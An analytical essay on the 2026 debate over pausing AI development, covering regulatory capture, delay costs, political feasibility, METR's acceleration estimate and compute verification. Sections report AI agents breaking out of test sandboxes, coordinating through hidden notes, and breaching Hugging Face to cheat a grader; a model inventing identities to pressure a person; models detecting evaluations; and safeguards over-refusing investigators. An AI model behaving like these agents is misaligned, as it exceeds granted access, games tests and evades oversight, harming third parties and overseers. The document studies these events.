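Late that night, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. Sacks had been the White House AI and crypto czar until March and still chaired President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. He wrote that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for the companies to agree not to build it, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). But he said they should stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would supersede product liability. If they didn't slow down voluntarily, he added, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

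Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep competitors out. In August, Sacks had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers. The columnist Erick Erickson made the argument at more length in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He argued that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a startup cannot, so requiring federal approval for models above a certain size would shut out startups but not Anthropic. As a precedent, he cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major long-distance airline in 40 years.

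Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had written nearly all of the column. The column misdates Sacks's post to a Friday, but its argument doesn't depend on the date.

Amodei had answered the charge in August, writing that the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below set levels of revenue or training spending, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026). A small startup would therefore not need an audit it couldn't afford. The exemption would help less once the startup was big enough to compete with Anthropic, because it would then face the costs.

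The airline example also supports a narrower conclusion than Erickson drew. In 1978 Congress voted to phase out the board's control over routes and fares, but left safety regulation with a separate agency. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, argued that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. An agency that decides who may compete is more useful to incumbents than one that decides whether a plane is fit to fly. Still, Amodei wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, and they could come to use that power to decide who may compete.

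Erickson's column also points to donors. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, and both have funded AI safety work. Sacks similarly called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". These ties are a good reason to want some evaluators with other sources of income. They are weaker evidence of a plot, since investors trying to protect their stake in Anthropic would be unlikely to fund groups whose leaders spread Coxon's attack on the company.

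The strength of the capture argument against a pause depends on what the pause forbids. According to the column, Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a pause banned only models stronger than the best existing one, Meta could catch up and Anthropic would lose its lead. If every company had to stop improving its own best model, the companies would keep their current ranking and "cartel" would be a fair description. The marchers' demand doesn't make clear which kind of pause they want.

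Sacks advised the companies to agree not to build something, but he also opposed any antitrust waiver. Without one, antitrust law may forbid competitors from making that agreement.

The dare still worked because the companies had promised so little. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out on September 16 that none of them had said which forthcoming model they would delay. Anthropic did not announce a delay to its next training run until November 30.

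### Liability and the mood at Dreamforce

Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. Product liability requires a company to compensate anyone injured by its defective product, which gives it a reason to make the product safer. Constantin noted that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability is also fairer to small companies than audits are, because the cost depends on the harm.

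Liability works badly for the largest harms. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, and if AI killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a claim. Liability could still discourage smaller accidents, and some of the precautions against those might prevent larger ones.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce and the host of Dreamforce, also favored liability. Herrera (2026), in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*, reported that in an interview two days before the march, Benioff dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity but compared current problems with AI to early mistakes in social media. He wanted companies to take responsibility "before people are hurt", and suggested applying product liability law to them, as courts do with carmakers. He declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies.

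Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told about 12,000 people at Benioff's keynote that there was no need for new laws, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026). He said a company that isn't confident in a product's safety should not release it. This is sensible advice about finished products, but it doesn't cover what a model does before release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had investigated models that acted without authorization during tests. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote the same day that AI companies have a natural incentive to make AI safe.

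Other speakers were more worried. Altman told Benioff on stage that the break-in at Hugging Face had been a terrifying wake-up call, and that companies should keep safety ahead of capabilities. Amodei again argued for pacing. But LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) concluded that Altman, Huang and Benioff all preferred self-regulation to legal constraints, while Amodei was slightly open to them.

The speakers had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that a pause would make less valuable, and Salesforce invests in some of the AI companies. Benioff told ABC7 San Francisco that the share offerings by OpenAI and Anthropic should bring more than $10 billion into the local economy. Much less is recorded about the views of the more than 43,000 people who attended the conference.

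### Lives and wealth lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was long known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he nevertheless compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. Superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths, so delaying it could also lead to deaths.

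His first calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that building it kills everyone at once. The average person then gains from building it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%.

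Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the danger over time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterward (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*. The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the result is negative. The table applies this formula to three starting risks and three rates of safety progress.

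| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no wait | 1 month | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |

Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if progress is negligible, people die during the wait for almost no gain in safety.

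Bostrom adds versions that allow for impatience, caution about gambling with one's life, and changing rates of safety progress. In most of them, the best wait is months or a few years. He thinks the best time to pause is after artificial general intelligence exists but before it is fully deployed, when researchers could study the real system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, the marchers wanted to pause too early.

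He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, and AI could then leap ahead when the pause ended. A temporary halt might also become permanent. He is more favorable to a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

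The argument counts less strongly against a pause than the 97% figure suggests. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives a wait of more than three years, which is longer than many campaigners would ask for.

The assumed death rate matters even more. The figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of a world population of roughly 8.3 billion. Bostrom's formula uses 2.5% because it assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and the same chance of dying each year at every age. Using 0.75% instead raises the wait in the table's first entry from zero to nearly five years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the lower figure suits only fairly short waits, but those are the ones in dispute.

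In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects on moral grounds that Bostrom counts only people alive today, which gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. He also thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of everyone dying. He wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Opponents of a pause could reply that the people who would die waiting for a cure haven't consented either. That is a fair point, but unlike extinction, a pause leaves the decision open.

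Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also accepts that effective anti-aging treatments developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait.

Delay also costs money. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company whose full-speed path takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, using figures from the AI Futures Project. The company may reach each milestone up to a year late. It first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original path. Because its computing power doubles every six months, after a year it can do the same capability research with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

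In one version of this plan, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two. That would be a severe shock for businesses that already depend on AI, but the loss is small compared with the benefit of avoiding most of a 75% risk. These figures describe a scenario rather than a forecast, and they depend on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured. If it produces less than 57% of what Gan assumes, no schedule can keep the risk below his monthly limit and still meet the deadline.

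The marchers' demand also leaves open what the companies should do with the computers that a pause would free. In Gan's model, if the companies used them only to serve more customers, they would learn nothing new about safety, and training the next AI model would be just as dangerous when the pause ended.

### Whether a pause is politically possible

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible "in theory". But it would take substantial cooperation between companies and governments in different countries, which she called "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments hold AI companies responsible for the risks they create, and limit data centers' access to electricity, water and other resources. A country could do either on its own. San Francisco's ban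 on new data centers was closer to her second suggestion than to what the marchers wanted.

Wachter's objection concerns what campaigners can win, not whether a pause would be good. It assumes that governments will keep seeing a race as in their interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question that assumption. Like the companies in the earlier payoff example, a government that expects losing control to be harmful enough has a selfish reason to prefer a mutual moratorium to a race. The paper describes the current room for a moratorium as limited, with some signs of change, and cites the lack of ways to verify an agreement as a practical obstacle.

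The White House was a large obstacle to any slowdown. The Trump administration had long favored light regulation to keep American companies ahead of China. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, Trump called AI doomsday scenarios exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", Herrera reported. On Monday, September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. That week TechRadar quoted Vice President JD Vance as saying that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". Sacks would take such requests as evidence of regulatory capture, while the marchers could ask why the government didn't agree to them.

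Trump then changed his tone. The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on November 19 that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

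Trump set up a task force on AI within three weeks of dismissing the danger as a hoax, so predictions about what is politically possible can quickly become outdated. Even so, a binding pause would be about as strong as regulation gets, and Trump's November statements were more compatible with testing requirements than with anything the marchers had asked for.

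## How near the danger is

Trump spoke of a hoax and the marchers of an emergency. They disagreed about whether companies are making AI more capable faster than they are learning to control it. By December 2026 there was fairly good evidence that development had sped up. The evidence about control was poorer, because the companies hold most of it and because the newest models often recognize when they are probably being tested.

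### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave AI agents separate tasks on isolated computers, with no internet access and no approved way to communicate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed both restrictions without being told to and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

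In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes where other agents could find them. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and rebuilding it happened to wipe the notes. The people leading the response did not know that agents had been using the service to cooperate. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had set up a new message board.

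Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed there came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so days of attacks on Hugging Face did not raise their scores. Some agents declined to join the attacks, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. One hesitated because the attack seemed to fall outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

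The harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence that public models were tampered with. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), five of the datasets belonged to customers. Agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it called in law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible.

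OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But he also said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

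Hugging Face found the intruders itself, with the help of AI, and went public on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was contained, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. For the question of control, the delay matters more than the damage, because a leading AI company failed to notice for more than a week that its agents were attacking another company.

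OpenAI's explanation is that it had not applied the safeguards it puts on released models. It later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's usual setup and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on behavior it already knew to look for. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, separately found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents up to July 21, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

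If OpenAI is right, the incident shows that a company with working controls left them off, not that nobody can control such agents. That is still a reason to doubt that the companies will be careful while they race. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused some training. On August 26 its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, was still on hold. Two days later the company began training the model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

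Anthropic had lesser incidents of its own. Bot Mutiny reported that Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during a UK government test to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. The testers found no evidence of real-world harm. In an internal statistics project, Claude got past a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia without being asked.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's assessors, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, staffing, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze data.

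METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with clear right answers. It relies on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
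| The same data under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A figure of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. The tests are also running out of hard questions, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

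Outsiders could not have reached the same result by watching products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump, at Mythos. The rest of the curve comes from unreleased models. This strengthens the case for evaluators inside the companies, and it means the public may not learn of an acceleration until months after it begins.

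METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, where researchers told it of only "signs of life".

Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than twice the labor. Suppose that better software and more computing power each supplied half of earlier progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). New software ideas need experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar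 reasoning to estimate that doubling progress takes roughly ten times as much labor, after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI helps them by a factor of about 12. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less than half the credit. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas will also buy more computing power to test them. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

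(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If both inputs triple, progress triples, but the computers account for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Reducing METR's 80% by 45% leaves 44% for AI. METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute, whereas Tadepalli is concerned with the computers used for experiments.

If AI labor alone drives progress, each better model can speed up work on its successor. If experiments are nearly as important, progress also depends on how many chips a company can get, and governments can restrict access to chips.

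### The missing evidence and Anthropic's threshold

According to Bot Mutiny, the key evidence that Anthropic redacted included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The missing details of bottlenecks are a serious omission because readers can't check why METR reached that conclusion.

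Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have come closer to testing the marchers' claim than anything METR published, because a company can double its speed and still be in control if its safety work keeps up.

Anthropic was more reassuring in public than in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version that METR read, the company put its central estimate just under two and said that exceeding two seemed "plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions can be accurate, but the public one gave little hint of how close the estimate was to two.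 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, it amended the filing to say that it had.

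The company added that it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. So it did not concede that its research was already going twice as fast, though Cotra thought it was, based on METR's figures. The company still expects AI to be a major cause of faster progress, and it said so in a securities filing, where misleading investors can be costly.

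The result surprised people who forecast AI progress for a living. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to Mowshowitz. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published after METR's result, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved their forecasts to earlier dates. They now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers entirely will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. Such a large change within three months could mean the evidence is dramatic, or that the forecasts were never very stable.

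### Safety tests that models recognize

In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. One test put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment they were not supposed to leave. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, as Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

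These figures count against the marchers' claim, because the newer model is better at finding security flaws and misbehaved about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5. Still, 3.1% is about one scenario in 32, and a company may run agents millions of times. "Low" was also higher than the "very low" Anthropic used before August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document. The blogger notes that Anthropic also found an eleven-month gap in its automated filters for chemical and biological misuse.

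Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in the institute's test.

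A model might behave better when it suspects a test, as a driver slows down near a police car, so tests could understate how often it misbehaves in real tasks. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and misbehaves in 3.1% overall. If suspicion makes no difference, it will misbehave in 3.1% of real tasks too. But if it misbehaves in only 1% of the scenarios where it suspects a test, it must misbehave in more than half of the others (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 53.5% = 3.1%). The 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

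Running more scenarios of the same kind would help only slowly. A thousand would include about 40 in which the model didn't suspect a test, and a model with a true failure rate of 3.1% would fail in one or two of those. Testers need scenarios that a model can't tell from ordinary work.

A model can consider that a scenario might be a test without believing that it is, and can believe it without behaving any differently. A model that suspects tests everywhere might even behave well in real use because of that suspicion. But the Hugging Face agents reasoned carefully about how the grader worked and acted on that reasoning, so there is good reason to take the problem seriously.

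### Amodei's six-month warning

In his September 12 essay, Amodei wrote of his "worry" that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Berkowitz shortened the warning to a takeover in as little as six months, the early end of Amodei's range. Amodei's forecast was about what agents could do, and he gave no probability that they would do it.

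He pointed to the Hugging Face incident, which he thought could have been far worse, and said that AI is improving at an accelerating rate without the necessary guardrails. METR's later estimate supports his claim about acceleration. At twice the old rate, 6 to 12 months would bring as much progress as one to two years did before. OpenAI also expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon, so careful testing at one company would not be enough.

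Extrapolating from one company to the whole internet is much harder to justify. Hugging Face was an unusually good target for agents looking for AI test answers, but they still got in one another's way, and some ignored requests from others to pause. Defenders also have AI, and Hugging Face's staff used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. However, the commercial models they tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff had to use an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. In an attack on thousands of companies at once, refusals like that could be very harmful.

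A botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be one of the worst technological disasters ever, but most people would survive it. Amodei expected the damage to keep growing as AI became more powerful. Hubinger and Coxon fear human extinction, but whether the damage would go that far depends on further steps that no incident so far has tested.

### The case for doubting a catastrophe

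Researchers have disagreed for years about how near the danger is. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI, according to Nolan. The survey is too old to show what researchers think of the 2026 models, but it shows that more than a fringe of them were worried in 2022.

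The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what it can reach and affect. People can therefore limit its power without first making its aims perfectly safe, using methods familiar from other dangerous technologies, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They also expect that a system will have to work well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a badly misaligned system should fail early and with little harm.

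Several facts from 2026 fit this view. OpenAI's usual safeguards greatly reduced the behavior behind the break-in, and sandbox-breaking fell sharply between two versions of Mythos. METR measured test scores and was uncertain how far they carry over to broader real-world abilities. The Internet Governance Project disputed in 2026 that self-improving software will become all-powerful. It could add that METR did not find AI improving itself without people.

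But the Hugging Face agents took access that nobody had given them, and they did so during testing, before any customer had to decide whether to trust them with even a minor job. A company can also use a new model in its own research immediately, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not hold back recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach could still work if companies apply strict controls from the first day of training, so their disagreement with the marchers is partly about whether companies in a race will do that.

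### What would change the picture

Another break-in by agents running under a company's full safeguards would be strong evidence for the marchers, since the company could not blame a test with relaxed safeguards. A second METR assessment that found AI making major contributions on its own to the central parts of training would also be strong evidence. A large rise in misbehavior when models can't recognize a test would suggest that the reassuring results were misleading.

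The case for doubting a catastrophe would gain the most support if models kept getting more capable while serious incidents became rarer, and if outside testers confirmed that monitoring caught attempts early. It would also gain support if the speed-up fell to about 1.3 times, or turned out to depend mostly on buying more computers. Anthropic could help settle the last point by publishing how much computing power its researchers use for experiments, and how much of it goes to safety.

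Two of the forecasts have dates. Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers by the end of that year. If companies still need people for the most important parts of training in 2028, Lifland and colleagues' forecast will have been too early. If what Amodei warned about doesn't happen in 2027, that would be weaker evidence against him, because he was describing what could happen without better guardrails. The evidence against both forecasts would be weaker if the companies had slowed AI development in the meantime.

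## Whether a pause could be checked, and what China would do

Any company or country that stopped training stronger models would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. Favaro and Clark made such proof a condition for a pause at Anthropic, but nobody had built the systems to provide it. In September 2026, Scott Singer still called the science of verification "nascent" in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). His co-author Anton Leicht added that the industry had yet to agree on what "paced" development means, so inspectors would have no standard to check against. A pause is easier to check than paced development, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power and a ban can limit that computing power.

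### What inspectors would look for

MIRI, whose president was among the announced speakers at the earlier marches, has drafted a treaty with such a limit. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs). Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

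The limit is low enough that companies would have to train new models with less computing power than many existing ones took, though people could keep using the existing ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With a fixed limit, inspectors also wouldn't have to judge whether a model is "more powerful", a term the marchers never defined.

Enforcing the limit would require combining several methods. Two MIRI researchers had assessed most of them a year earlier in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

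| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting advanced chips | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips that owners hid before the count began | Only in part; there is no worldwide register |
| Locating data centers | Large sites, through power use and intelligence | Small sites, and what the chips inside are doing | Yes, with tools governments already have |
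| Reporting large training runs | Declared runs over the limit, and reports that don't fit a site's chip records | Runs on chips nobody has declared | Companies could report now, but the technology for checking them is unfinished |
| Inspecting sites | Missing chips and tampering with monitors | Sites the inspectors don't know about | Yes, if the host country agrees |
| Interviewing staff | Banned research, and stories that don't match | Small teams that keep a secret well | Yes, and other agreements offer precedents |
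| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret projects that no inspector suspects | Projects whose staff approve of them or are afraid | In some places, such as California under SB 53 |

Counting chips is practical because only a few companies can make advanced ones. Inspectors could visit declared data centers immediately, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might report their location by answering servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Seattle within five milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometers. But each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer instead. Scher and Thiergart thought this method needed better chip security first.

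Inspectors could check reports of training runs using what the two researchers call compute accounting. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The company explains 7 million of them, and inspectors confirm this by rerunning a sample of the work. If each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours. The 200,000 unexplained hours are too few to hide such a run, but three months of them would be enough. The inspectors would also need to rerun the work in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, and no such data center exists.

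Separate devices could do some of this checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes sensors that would measure a site's power use and network taps that would intercept data passing between chips, to see whether the power use and data match the declared work. Engineers could add these devices to chips already in use, but would first have to solve some security problems. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one such device, a tamper-proof processor attached to each AI chip, would take less than two years to design and test.

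Interviews would be manageable because few people can do frontier research. Scher and colleagues put the number at thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Whistleblowers are the best hope of finding a project that keeps its chips off every register, but an engineer on a secret military project would take a much greater risk than an Anthropic employee in San Francisco.

### Progress that chip counts miss

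Better algorithms would weaken any limit based on computing power. At the same assumed speed, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. After two years at that rate, the hidden cluster could train an equally capable model in about five months. Keeping the original level of protection would then mean monitoring clusters as small as two chips. Some advances also come all at once, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

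The draft treaty would therefore also ban research toward more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The ban would also be harder to enforce than the limit on training, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. The treaty would allow medium-sized training runs only if they used approved techniques, and inspectors would check those runs for new methods.

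A hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips each could in principle work together to finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks, although slow connections between them would make it take longer. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips at monitored sites, but not at undeclared ones. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but outside links that carry only enough data to answer users' questions in text. Training across several groups would then be very inefficient.

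The hardest problem for the marchers' version of a pause would be that existing models stay in use. A company could obey the training limit while using thousands of copies of its best model to search for better algorithms. A monitor that only distinguishes training from ordinary use could not tell this research from serving customers. When the pause ended, or if the company broke it, its next model could improve on the last by much more than usual.

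Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before such models existed, because afterward inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. By September 2026, AI was already leading more than a quarter of Anthropic's research, so it may be too late to stop before that point. Embedded evaluators with access to internal logs could catch a cooperative company using AI this way. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse work that violates an agreement. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the models of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for later ones.

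### What arms control suggests

Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed needed years of development, but they argued that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If they are right, checking a pause depends mainly on whether governments would let inspectors in.

The Soviet Union long refused to allow on-site inspections, which was an obstacle to arms control during the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). When the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements in the early 1970s, they relied on "national technical means", such as satellites, seismographs and spying, to verify compliance.

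Those methods would be less useful for AI. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos and spot large data centers, but they can't show whether the chips inside a data center are training a model or answering questions. Unlike the first missile agreements, an AI agreement would therefore need some access to buildings from the beginning.

Inspectors' access could be narrow. They might visit only the largest clusters and open a few randomly chosen racks to check the remote monitors for tampering. If they opened 50 racks out of 1,000 and the host had tampered with 50, they would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of those. If the host had tampered with only ten, the chance would be about 40%, so inspectors would need to return several times. Small violations are hard to catch this way, but they also free fewer chips for a secret run.

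### How much time a lead buys

Amodei doubts that democracies can wait for such an agreement, and thinks that if they slow down alone, they can safely give up only as much time as their lead over China. If they slowed more, he argues, Chinese projects could pull ahead, ignore the risks that American companies try to prevent, and be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

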